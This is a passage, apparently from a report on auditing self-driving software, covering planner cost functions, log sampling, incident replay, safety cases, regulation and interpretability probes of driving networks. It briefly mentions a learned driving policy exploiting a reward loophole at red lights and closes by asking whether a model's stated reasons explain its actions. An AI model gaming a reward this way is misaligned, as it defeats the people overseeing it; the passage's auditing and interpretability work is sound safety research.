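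Settings files can also be out of date, or other code can override them. The auditor should change each important setting, run the software again and check whether the behaviour changes.

### Reading a cost function

*Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the cost function that openpilot used at the time to follow the car ahead.

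| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | A gap shorter than desired, rising steeply | 5 |
| Distance | Any difference from the desired gap | 0.1 |
| Acceleration | Speeding up or braking | 10 |
| Jerk | Sudden changes in acceleration | 20 |

The weights alone suggest that openpilot put comfort far above keeping its distance. But the terms have different units and shapes, so the auditor needs their formulas. Let *s* be the number of metres by which the gap is too short, *v* the car's speed, *a* its acceleration and *j* its jerk:

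time to collision = exp(0.3*s* / (√(*v* + 0.5) + 0.1)) − 1

distance = *s* / (0.05*v* + 0.5)

acceleration = *a*(0.1*v* + 1)

jerk = *j*(0.1*v* + 1)

Zhou and colleagues print the total as a plain weighted sum. That formula would reward hard braking, because braking is negative acceleration and would lower the total. The program squares each term before weighting it. This mismatch is a good reason to check a company's description against its code. The next table uses the squared terms for a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its figures are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

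| Situation | Cost at that moment |
|---|---|
| 5 m too close | 2 |
| 15 m too close | 24 |
| 25 m too close | 110 |
| Braking at 1 m/s² | 90 |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 810 |

The planner therefore lets the car be a few metres too close rather than brake sharply, but the penalty for closeness rises quickly as the gap shrinks. This comparison covers a single moment, whereas the planner adds up the penalties over the next two seconds, so a little braking now can lower the total if it corrects a gap that would otherwise stay too short.

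The desired gap also changes with the traffic:

desired gap = *vτ* − (*v*ₗ − *v*)*τ* + (*v*² − *v*ₗ²) / 2*B*

Here *v*ₗ is the speed of the car ahead, *τ* is a time setting and *B* is the maximum braking. Suppose *τ* is 1.5 seconds and *B* is 8 m/s². When both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap is 30 metres. If the car ahead slows to 15 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 48 metres, so a car that was at the desired gap is now 18 metres too close. The planner therefore responds to closing speed through the desired gap, although none of the four penalties refers to it directly.

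*Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* contains a later version of the program, in which many other numbers also affect how the car drives. The driver chooses a "personality", which affects both the weights and the following distance. In the 2024 code, the three personalities set target time gaps of 1.25, 1.45 and 1.75 seconds, so at 30 m/s the longest gap is 15 metres more than the shortest. The code also caps acceleration at 1.6 m/s² from rest and 0.8 m/s² at 25 m/s, but only in one of its two driving modes.

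An auditor could also learn from the programmers' comments. According to one, the function that calculates sideways acceleration is incorrect. According to another, the collision warning waits for a counter to pass two only because the radar is "glitchy". An outside tester might have interpreted that delay as a preference for fewer false alarms.

A separate low-level controller operates the accelerator and brakes to meet the planner's targets, so the same planner weights can produce different behaviour in a car with weaker brakes or a poorly tuned controller. Zhou and colleagues, who checked their results on a 2019 Honda Civic, found that a slow controller can make each car in a line lose more speed than the one in front, even when the planner alone would not.

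Apollo's numbers are even easier to misread. *Lattice Planner规划算法权重*, a blog post that copies them from one of Apollo's planners, lists a weight of 10 for travel along the road, 10 for sideways comfort and 5 for collision. The planner separately rejects any path on which the car would collide and uses the collision weight only to rank the remaining paths, so these weights don't show that Baidu values progress twice as highly as avoiding collisions.

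An auditor could also read too much into a large weight. The sample cost function in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) gives obstacles a weight of 1,000 and jerk a weight of 0.1. But the obstacle penalty is zero until the robot enters a buffer around the obstacle, and it then grows with the square of the intrusion. Being one centimetre inside the buffer adds only as much penalty as a gentle jerk of 1 m/s³. The width of the buffer is therefore a better guide than the weight to how close the robot will pass.

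Some researchers write priorities in a form that is easier to audit. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) sorts driving rules into four tiers and gives violations weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. An auditor can see the intended order from the weights. They still allow trade-offs between tiers, so the auditor would also check whether the planner could accept a large violation in a lower tier to avoid a tiny one in a higher tier.

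### When a network replaces the formula

openpilot has been abandoning its readable planner in stages. At first, a network predicted the path a human would take, and the cost-based planner worked out how to follow it. comma.ai then removed that planner from the car's steering but kept using it in training, to calculate the answers the network should learn. Its release notes for *openpilot 0.10* report that it has now gone from both the training and the car, for steering in all modes and for speed in Experimental mode. A world model, which is a network that has learned how driving scenes develop, supervises the training instead. In Chill mode, handwritten rules for following the car ahead remain.

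An owner can therefore look up the intended following distance in one mode but has to measure it in the other. In that second mode, an auditor no longer has a weight to change to see whether the car follows more closely, or a formula to calculate what it would do at an untested speed. The old planner needed careful tuning to be "just the right amount of aggressive", and comma.ai expected the change to improve speed control significantly.

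The auditor also has to examine the training data. The same release notes mention that when comma.ai trained its network to detect the car ahead, its data filter had been discarding 78% of low-speed frames. Adjusting the filter reduced that to 52% and made detection of stopped cars much better. The filter determined how much the network learned about stopped cars, even though nobody would call it a priority. An auditor should check which recordings the filters remove and whether some kinds of people appear mostly in those recordings.

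An auditor with the reward formula should look for loopholes like the one Sisask and colleagues' car found at red lights, and test whether the finished car exploits them.

### Sampling the logs

Driving logs record what the software detected, predicted and chose in real traffic. If the company picks the examples, it can pick ones where the software did well without meaning to deceive anyone, because engineers tend to remember the cases they have studied and fixed. The auditor should ask for an index of every trip in a given period and choose trips from it at random.

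If the software mislabels people pushing bicycles in 1% of encounters, a random sample of 300 such encounters will probably contain at least one error, but 300 that engineers have already reviewed might contain none.

Finding the 300 encounters is difficult because a search of the logs for the label "pedestrian" will miss everyone the software labelled as something else, as Uber's software did with Herzberg. People have to review the raw camera and lidar recordings, or the auditor has to run a different detector on them. A second detector can miss the same people in the dark, so some human review should cover clips in which neither detector found anyone.

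Logs also have gaps. A car that stores detailed data only after hard braking will keep few records of people it failed to detect. The auditor should find out what triggers recording before drawing conclusions from a low error count.

An auditor can use fewer tests when the software is divided into separate stages. Bagnell argues that engineers can check whether the software reads a traffic light correctly without testing every combination of surrounding vehicles. With ten kinds of light and 1,000 traffic situations, checking the two separately takes about 1,010 tests rather than 10,000. But stages that pass separate tests can still fail when combined, as Waymo's did around school buses, so the auditor also needs some tests of the complete system.

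### Replaying an incident

Replay means running recorded sensor data through the software again, unchanged or altered. The auditor first runs the data unchanged. If the software does not repeat the decision it made on the road, something is missing from the copy, and later comparisons will be unreliable.

The auditor then changes one thing at a time. Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash made many changes together. The auditor would instead simulate the crash once with the tracking history kept when the label changed, once with pedestrians given the goal of crossing, and once with the label forced to "pedestrian". The auditor would also try the changes in pairs, because giving pedestrians a goal has no effect on someone the software never labels a pedestrian.

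Replay can also help show whether a car failed to brake because it didn't recognize a person or because it gave that person low priority, which is very hard to tell from outside. If the planner receives a probability that someone is in the way, the auditor can replace that number and raise it step by step until the car brakes. This reveals the car's braking threshold, regardless of how well its sensors detected the person.

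An end-to-end model may have no such number to replace. The auditor can edit the recorded images instead, for example by brightening the person's coat, but this changes what the network detects without isolating how much weight the network gives to what it detects. Researchers have begun to change the internal activity of such networks directly.

Recorded data become misleading once the software behaves differently from the original run. Suppose the new version brakes at 5 m/s² two seconds before the old one did. After those two seconds, the real car would be 10 metres further back, but the recording still shows the view from the old position. A person ahead therefore looks larger and clearer than they would have, which makes the new software appear better at detecting them.

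A simulator avoids this by generating the view from the new position, but it can still make the software look better than it is. Its pedestrians may move exactly as the software predicts, or its cameras may be cleaner than real ones. In the tests of the tiered planner, the cost function included a term that weakly favoured the path in the original recording, so the recorded driver's good judgement could help the planner. An auditor would remove that term and run the tests again.

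The risk is greater when the developer trains and tests the car in the same simulated world. comma.ai trained *openpilot 0.11*'s driving model entirely in a learned simulator, where a neural network generates the video. A driving network can learn that simulator's quirks, and a test in the same simulator will not expose them. The simulator also works on compressed images. comma.ai found that the compression did not noticeably harm driving overall, but an auditor would want to check whether a distant child is still visible after compression.

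The choice of incidents affects the result too. Aurora simulated fatal crashes involving tractor-trailers between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022 and, according to Bagnell, found that none would have happened with its software driving. This is encouraging evidence that the software can avoid mistakes human drivers make. But these crashes predate driverless lorries, so they include none that only software would cause. The auditor should add near misses from Aurora's own test fleet and incidents from other self-driving companies.

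### Comparing the results with the company's claims

The last step is to turn each public statement about priorities into a claim that the evidence could contradict. Suppose a company says that safety always comes before progress. The auditor could search the logs for cases where the planner evaluated a path that gave a cyclist at least a metre more room and added less than two seconds of delay. If the planner rejected that path in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, the company would need to explain why. An oncoming lorry, for example, may have made the wider path more dangerous, so the auditor would have to examine a sample of the 1,000.

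A clean result can mean only that the goals never conflicted, as with Waymo's cars at school buses before the August 2025 update. An auditor who knew that the software had rules for waiting and for keeping out of the way could have replayed an ordinary stop, changed the software's inputs to indicate that the car was obstructing the bus, and seen the car drive off. This test can be run without a crash or violation, but only by someone who has read the rules closely enough to suspect a conflict.

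The auditor also has to decide which claims to test and how much room counts as safe. Publishing those choices before seeing the results would make it harder for either side to adjust them afterwards.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Many companies organise their own evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It states a main claim, such as "The car can carry passengers in central Phoenix without a driver," then sets out the narrower claims that support it, the evidence for each and the assumptions that connect them.

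The most useful part of a safety case is its written assumptions. In a safety case for its test cars, Uber would have had to claim that the operator would intervene when the software failed to predict a crossing. A reviewer could then have asked how often operators looked away from the road, and found the answer in Uber's own video of them.

UL 4600, first published by the standards organisation UL in 2020 and drafted under Philip Koopman's lead, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. It covers subjects including perception, machine learning, prediction and planning, and lists hazards that developers might overlook. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements on the road that would show whether the safety case's assumptions were wrong. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test, and companies can choose whether to follow it.

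Neither a safety case nor UL 4600 requires a company to publish what its planner optimises. The company has to argue that the planner's behaviour is acceptably safe, but it can do so with test results, without stating how many seconds of delay the planner would accept for an extra metre of clearance. An outsider could therefore read a strong safety case and learn nothing about the planner's priorities. The people who write a safety case can also mislead themselves, because they start from the conclusion that the car is safe and look for evidence to support it.

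Published outside audits have mostly examined company processes. Motional announced in 2021 that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had assessed its cars before their driverless tests in Las Vegas. In late 2025, Waymo announced that outside auditors had reviewed its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes. In both cases the company commissioned the work and released a summary. An audit like Waymo's can establish that the company has a sound procedure for deciding when software is ready, but not what trade-offs the software makes.

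The most revealing outside review is still Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash, which Cruise also paid for. The funding source matters less when the auditor chooses the cases and has the right to publish. A regulator could make both a condition of a permit.

### Who can demand access

Governments differ most in whether they examine the system before or after it carries passengers.

| Jurisdiction | Check before use | What officials can demand |
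|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None, because the company certifies its own vehicle | Sworn answers and records once NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| California | State permits for testing and deployment | Written answers with the application, crash reports and further information |
| European Union | Type approval by a national authority | Confidential design documents, open to inspection, plus audits and tests |
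| United Kingdom | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with the full system planned for the second half of 2027 | Information, interviews and entry to premises, with criminal penalties for hiding or falsifying safety information |
| China | Ministry approval of each model, and local permits | Test results and data from a compulsory driving recorder |

As written, the British law goes furthest. It creates inspectors who can investigate incidents without having to assign blame, much as the NTSB does, and it makes a company legally responsible for how its authorised cars drive. The cars must meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which describes an outcome and leaves the company free to choose the software's objective.

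The EU has approved automated systems under a dedicated regulation since 2022. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) notes that an American certificate would therefore not let Tesla sell its Cybercab robotaxi in Europe. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer may keep its most sensitive documents but has to let the approval authority inspect them.

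The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, might eventually require more. It mandates technical documentation, record-keeping and controls on training data for high-risk AI. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that these duties apply to cars only when the European Commission writes them into vehicle law, and only to AI that counts as a "safety component". The laws on machinery and lifts use that term only for parts the product can run without. Almost everything that matters for safety in a self-driving car is also necessary for driving, so regulators still have to decide which parts the term covers.

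A UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. It combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests, and reporting after launch. China approved its first two models for limited automated driving in December 2025, on specified roads and with a human ready to take over. Since January 2026, China has had a national standard for recorders in automated cars, which should make incidents easier to reconstruct. None of these regulatory systems requires a company to make its cost function or training rewards public.

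In the United States, after the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended in 2019 that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that the agency evaluate each one. NHTSA left the assessments voluntary. In January 2025 it proposed a programme with independent reviews of safety cases, but joining would also be voluntary. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. In 2025, California's motor vehicle department proposed a similar requirement for permits.

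### The Cybercab query

Tesla's Cybercab shows how the American system works when the regulator doubts a company's certification. The two-seat car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial service with it in Austin on 3 September 2026, after certifying that it met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the query is meant to examine the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

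On 10 September the agency issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reported a maximum penalty of $139 million. Centrum.cz gives the rate as $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, the fine for one unanswered request would take nearly 14 years to reach the maximum, and the fine for all 21 would take about eight months.

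The hardest request for Tesla to answer probably concerns the brakes. According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), the federal standard requires a foot control for them, and the Cybercab has none. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a driverless car. NHTSA is rewriting several of those rules, but Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

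NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls for certification, what the car's top speed is, and where and when it can operate, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026). The reported requests do not cover how the car classifies people or what its planner gives up to make progress. The federal standards have no rule on either subject, so a Cybercab could pass this inquiry without anyone learning more about its priorities.

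Tesla responded by a later deadline of 30 October and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that the only substantial document that remained public was a 30-page guide for emergency crews, and that NHTSA had not found that the car violated any standard.

Tesla could have applied for an exemption instead. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, did so and can deploy its own car without manual controls, but Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) notes that this route allows at most 2,500 vehicles a year. An exemption lets the regulator set conditions in advance, which could include access for an independent auditor.

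### Regulating by outcomes alone

Many people in the industry would rather have regulators judge cars by their crash records than by their software. The public cares whether a car hits people, however well its cost function is documented. Crash rates also apply equally to Waymo's mixed design, Tesla's single network and later designs, whereas a rule about cost functions would already be out of date for openpilot's Experimental mode. Inspectors might discourage designs that drive better by demanding readable software. Waymo's record of far fewer injuries than human drivers is good evidence that a company can achieve safe driving without disclosing its software's objective.

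The weakness of this approach is that outcome data arrives late and describes averages. Waymo's cars still haven't driven enough miles for a firm comparison of deaths, and every update changes the system that produced the record. An audit of Uber's list of goals, by contrast, could have found its most important omission before anyone was hurt.

Averages can also hide harm to small groups. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of the pedestrians a fleet injures, and a new release triples their risk. Total pedestrian injuries would rise by only 2%. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from random variation until the fleet had injured roughly 10,000 people. Separate records for wheelchair users would reveal it sooner, but someone would still have to be injured first. An auditor could ask on the first day whether the software has an object class for wheelchair users and replay a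 few hundred encounters with them.

Carmakers can give auditors inside access without making the information public. In the 2016 IEEE Spectrum article *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman pointed out that aviation has engineering representatives who work inside the manufacturers under nondisclosure agreements. He wanted carmakers to explain to an independent agency what their algorithms rely on, whether their training and test data are representative, and why their simulations can be trusted. His example was a car trained to avoid people who all happened to be wearing orange safety shirts. The car might have learned to avoid orange shirts, and it would do well in tests until it encountered someone wearing a different colour.

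The case for judging self-driving software by its outcomes is strongest for common crashes, where there is plenty of data and a good record is hard to fake. It is much weaker for rare situations, small groups of people and newly released software. In those cases, an auditor with inside access could find a problem before it hurts anyone.

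## Reading the neural network's internal activity

In openpilot's Experimental mode, a neural network controls the speed, and no line of code specifies the following distance. An auditor who has the network's weights can still run it on any recorded scene and save all its activations, the numbers it calculates between the input and the path. The auditor can compare the activations from a scene with a cyclist to those from the same scene without one to find how they differ, then alter the activations and see whether the path changes.

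### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a fact about the scene from one layer's activations:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The *h* values are the activations. The auditor takes thousands of scenes that people have labelled and adjusts the *w* values and *b* until the score is high when a cyclist is present and low otherwise. The driving network does not change. If the probe also works on new scenes, the layer contains information about cyclists, and researchers call that information decodable. The *w* values also define a direction, and adding a positive multiple of them to the activations raises the score.

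A probe finds only the concepts an auditor tests for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" and then rebuild the original activations from them. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as a red light or a left turn. A person then names each feature after looking at the scenes that activate it most strongly.

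An intervention changes some activations while the network is running, and the remaining layers then finish the calculation. If increasing the activations along the "cyclist" direction makes the planned path slower, the later layers respond to that direction.

### Information that the network does not use

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and calculates three intermediate values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. It multiplies the first and third values by zero, so its output is the second. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, but changing that value from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9.

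A driving network could treat cyclists the same way. Its early layers may encode a bicycle only because a bicycle changes the picture, while the layers that choose the path don't use that information. The probe can't reveal this because its training doesn't depend on what the network does with the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers train the probe separately, after the network is trained.

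A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. If most cyclists in the labelled scenes ride in marked cycle lanes, a "cyclist" probe may be detecting the lane markings. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), more complicated probes can also score well by exploiting noise.

Recent experiments on language models suggest that the problem is common. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked a model's features in two ways: by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's answers. Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the answers, though a smaller group mattered to both. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary probes could decode a quantity from a toy network and from the language model Llama-2-7B, but changing the models' activity along the probes' directions did not have the intended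 effect.

That second result makes negative findings hard to interpret. If shifting the network's activity along the "cyclist" direction leaves the path unchanged, the network may not use information about cyclists, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. Researchers can address this by choosing the direction for its effect on the output instead of for how well it decodes the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test with interventions.

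### How driving networks encode nearby vehicles

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to three driving networks. One had learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, SMART, is an existing network that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three were trained on Waymo's open motion data, which consists of nine-second traffic recordings. The first two networks received a map and the positions, speeds and sizes of vehicles, so they didn't have to recognise anything in camera images.

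The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres across. They trained probes to predict which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. They also trained probes on the raw inputs, so that any difference in score would show what the network had added.

Probes on the policies' activations did little better than probes on the raw inputs. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false ones. For the imitation policy, it stayed below 0.10, while random guessing among 64 squares would score under 0.02. After training on 80,000 scenes, this policy's activations beat the raw inputs by 0.061 at one second and by 0.016 at four. The reinforcement-learning policy's activations, after 10,000 scenes, were ahead by 0.056 at one second and very slightly behind at four. By contrast, probes for the imitation policy's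 own future position scored above 0.50. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so the low scores don't prove that the predictions were absent.

With more training data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but their activations still responded to nearby vehicles that were moving away as well as to those coming closer.

Ordinary driving scores gave little sign of this. The reinforcement-learning policy reached its destination in 98.9% of test scenes and hit another vehicle in 2.3%. Jeon and colleagues then removed vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes, which should have made driving easier. When they removed every other vehicle, both policies left the road more often and made less progress. The researchers infer that the policies had come to depend on other vehicles in ways unrelated to avoiding them, probably because the recordings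 contain so few empty roads. The effect shrank as the training data grew, which fits that explanation.

Four, three and two seconds before a collision, the probes decoded only a weak, spread-out signal for the area close to the car from the imitation policy. The signal became concentrated there only in the last second. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres in a second, about the distance it needs to stop if it brakes hard at once. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to give much data. The analysis covers only drives that ended in a collision, so it leaves out cases where a policy predicted the danger early and avoided it. The result therefore helps explain the crashes but doesn't show that the policies usually predict late.

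### Correcting a mistaken prediction

Jeon and colleagues then edited the predictions to see whether the car's plan would follow. In the early layer they chose, each vehicle has its own list of 128 numbers, *g*. They changed one vehicle's list to

*g*′ = *g* + *αw*

where *w* is the average probe direction for the position they wanted the network to predict, and *α* is the strength of the push. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and a second probe on a later layer decoded the car's own plan.

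In some scenes, the researchers gave another vehicle a new predicted path, such as one that crossed the self-driving car's path, and checked whether the car's plan adapted. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved.

| Network | Plan adapted to a new prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
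| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

Across the three networks, correcting a mistake improved the plan in 20 of 34 cases. This is reasonable evidence that predictions about other vehicles affect the plan but often don't determine it. The imitation policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of 15. The reinforcement-learning policy sped up in 11 of 16. These counts don't show whether the imitation policy's frequent failure to speed up when the road clears reflects a cautious priority learned from human drivers or merely a weak connection between two parts of the network.

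The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers decoded the plan with another probe instead of letting the car drive on, so they measured a change inside the network, not in the car's driving. They tried random positions for comparison, which left the plan unchanged or made it worse, but they report only examples of this and no success rate.

### Features that change the path

Camera-based planners are closer to what commercial cars use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that receives one front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The planner generates 50 candidate paths, estimates how far each is from what a human driver would do, and picks the closest. The autoencoder for the planner's last layer has 384 features, at most 24 of which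 can be active at once.

Groups of features that tended to be active together matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. The instruction is one of the network's inputs, which makes this match less impressive. The researchers also ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three instructions and two motion histories. About 67% of the variation in the features came from the instruction and motion alone, and about 33% involved the image. These shares depend on which combinations the researchers chose. Still, an auditor who finds a feature that is active near pedestrians should check whether it responds to the pedestrians or to the low speed at which cars usually pass them.

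One way to check is to edit one part of the scene and keep the rest the same. Gagvani and colleagues used an AI image editor to add a pedestrian to 145 scenes, turn a green light red in 193 and add a stop sign to 46. They measured how each feature responded, then increased that feature's activity directly and measured the change in braking. If a feature responds to an added pedestrian and also makes the car brake, the auditor has found a link between detecting people and stopping for them. The two effects had the expected relationship in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.172. Faulty edits may partly explain the weak result. In one scene, the AI editor deleted some parked cars as well as adding a stop sign.

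Raising single features had more predictable effects. The researchers tested each feature on the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. The best braking feature increased braking in all 64, and braking rose fairly steadily as they raised the feature further. The best feature for sideways movement shifted the path in a consistent direction in 95% of its scenes. But the braking feature belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving fast and straight, so an auditor who named it after those scenes might have called it "open road" and missed its effect on braking.

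Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths. This reduced the average error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres on an error of 1.40 metres. The same correction reduced the error by 2.74% with the original activations and by 2.86% with an encoder trained from scratch on only this task. The sparse features therefore added 0.70 and 0.58 percentage points over these alternatives.

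*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) came closer to finding a priority. It studied two planners, iPad and GTRS, that learn to predict the NAVSIM benchmark's score for each candidate path. GTRS makes a separate prediction for each part of that score, such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights, so the researchers could trace which features affected each part.

Features that respond to a car ahead affected every part of the planner's scoring, including the traffic-light score. Cars often queue at lights, so the planner had apparently learned to treat a queue as a sign of a traffic light. A tester who only saw the car stop behind other cars could wrongly conclude that it was obeying the signal. Testers could check for this on a track by using a red light with no cars waiting at it.

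The researchers then set three features to zero throughout the evaluation, and GTRS's overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Adding the autoencoder had earlier lowered that score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the net gain over the original planner was 0.069. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Three features out of a few hundred had been shifting the planner's trade-off towards progress, although nobody had explicitly specified that trade-off. It is still unclear what the features respond to in a scene.

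The study also found that removing the rear camera's image did not change iPad's features, so the planner evidently did not use a camera it was supposed to have. This finding is simpler, and any auditor could use it.

### Making a planner use named concepts

Researchers at Motional and MIT tried building the concepts into the planner. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) started with a planner that rewards each candidate path for resembling human driving. They replaced the layer that calculates the reward with a classifier for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and added a final layer that calculates the reward from the classifier's outputs alone. Driving performance in simulation changed by less than 1%.

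In this design, called CW-Net, the planner bases its choice only on the concepts, so they can't be unused information. That made the readings useful on a test track. When the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone, the safety driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". The driver moved the car further from some parked cars, the value fell, and the car drove on. In an online study, the explanations improved the understanding of 8 of 9 Motional staff and 27 of 30 members of the public.

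The evidence that the concepts affect the path is stronger than the evidence that their names are accurate. On new data the classifier's average precision was 23%, so about three in four of its detections were wrong. The output called "approaching stopped vehicle" certainly affects the path, but it may respond to many other things, and it rose beside the traffic cone when no stopped vehicle was there.

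In Motional's test with the cyclist, the planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a safety backup applied the brakes. The "close to cyclist" output stayed below 1% throughout. That reading alone could have meant that the classifier was poor at recognising cyclists. The researchers settled the question by checking the planner's configuration, which did not include cyclists among its inputs. An auditor could have found the same fault by reading the list of inputs, without analysing the network.

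CW-Net also requires much more than a copy of the weights. Its developers trained it on 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. It is a modified planner that imitates the original, so its concepts explain the modified version rather than the original. An auditor would have to show separately that the two behave alike in the relevant situations.

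### Examining the response to a person pushing a bicycle

Nobody has published this test on a commercial car, but the methods above suggest how it could work. The auditor would start with recordings of people walking, cycling and pushing bicycles, including some at night and away from crossings.

The auditor first finds out which label can be decoded from the network's activity, by training probes for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" on ordinary examples and then applying them to the people pushing bicycles. Those people have to be left out of the training examples, because a probe trained on them as pedestrians would learn to label them pedestrians whether or not the network treats them that way. Another probe, like those of Jeon and colleagues, can estimate where the network predicts the person will be two seconds later.

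When a prediction can be decoded from the network's activity matters as much as whether it is correct. In Tempe, Uber's car could have stopped within its ordinary braking limits until about 2.2 seconds before impact. If "will cross the lane" can be decoded only 1.5 seconds before impact, it comes too late for an ordinary stop, even if it is correct.

The auditor then shifts the activations from "cyclist" towards "pedestrian", lets the network compute its path, and compares the braking with the braking after random shifts of the same size. The shift should not exceed the level the probe measures for a clearly visible pedestrian in daylight, because activations outside the normal range can produce meaningless paths.

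| What the probes find | Effect of the intervention | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a person | Raising "pedestrian, crossing" to its daylight level makes the car brake | The network failed to detect the person |
| "Cyclist", continuing along the next lane | Changing it to "pedestrian, crossing" makes the car brake | A wrong label or path prediction |
| "Pedestrian, crossing", early and at its daylight level | The car brakes only when the auditor also lowers a feature that favours progress | The network gives the person too little weight |
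| "Pedestrian, crossing", early and at its daylight level | No push changes the braking | The network doesn't use this information, or the probe found the wrong direction |

The third row describes a car that detects someone and drives on anyway, which is the hardest case for an outsider to identify. Even here, the auditor should repeat the test with several probes and with edited images, because each method can fail in a different way.

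The network's design affects how precise the test can be. The networks that Jeon and colleagues studied store separate numbers for each vehicle, so an auditor can edit one vehicle's numbers without changing the others. In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, a single list of 384 numbers summarises the whole scene before the planner generates its paths. Pushing that list towards "pedestrian" might affect the car's response to everyone in view.

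### Distance from a complete objective

The networks in these studies are small or experimental. The two policies that Jeon and colleagues trained have 1.2 million and 1.4 million weights, while Tesla's driving model reportedly has about 3 billion. Motional tested a real car, but Tomov describes its planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. Gagvani and colleagues compared planned paths with recorded ones, so their results don't show how a car would behave if it kept driving with an altered feature.

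The auditor's choice of concepts also limits what these methods can find. Someone who probes for pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users won't discover that the network responds differently to people in dark coats. Sparse autoencoders help because they don't need a list of concepts, but people still have to interpret the resulting features. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning. The four groups that Gagvani and colleagues described cover only 161 of their 384 features.

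None of these researchers recovered a complete objective, even from a small planner, and none examined the software in a commercial car. A complete objective would specify how much delay to trade for extra clearance around a cyclist in every situation the car might meet. An auditor could measure one such trade-off by raising a "cyclist nearby" feature step by step and recording how many seconds the car loses for each extra half-metre of clearance. The result would apply only to one kind of scene on one software release.

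## Whether the system's stated reasons explain its driving

Some driving models write a reason in plain English before they output a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, for example, might write "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" and then plan the next 6.4 seconds of driving. If these reasons reliably reflected what produced the path, an investigator could learn a lot about a car's priorities from its log, without measuring activations.

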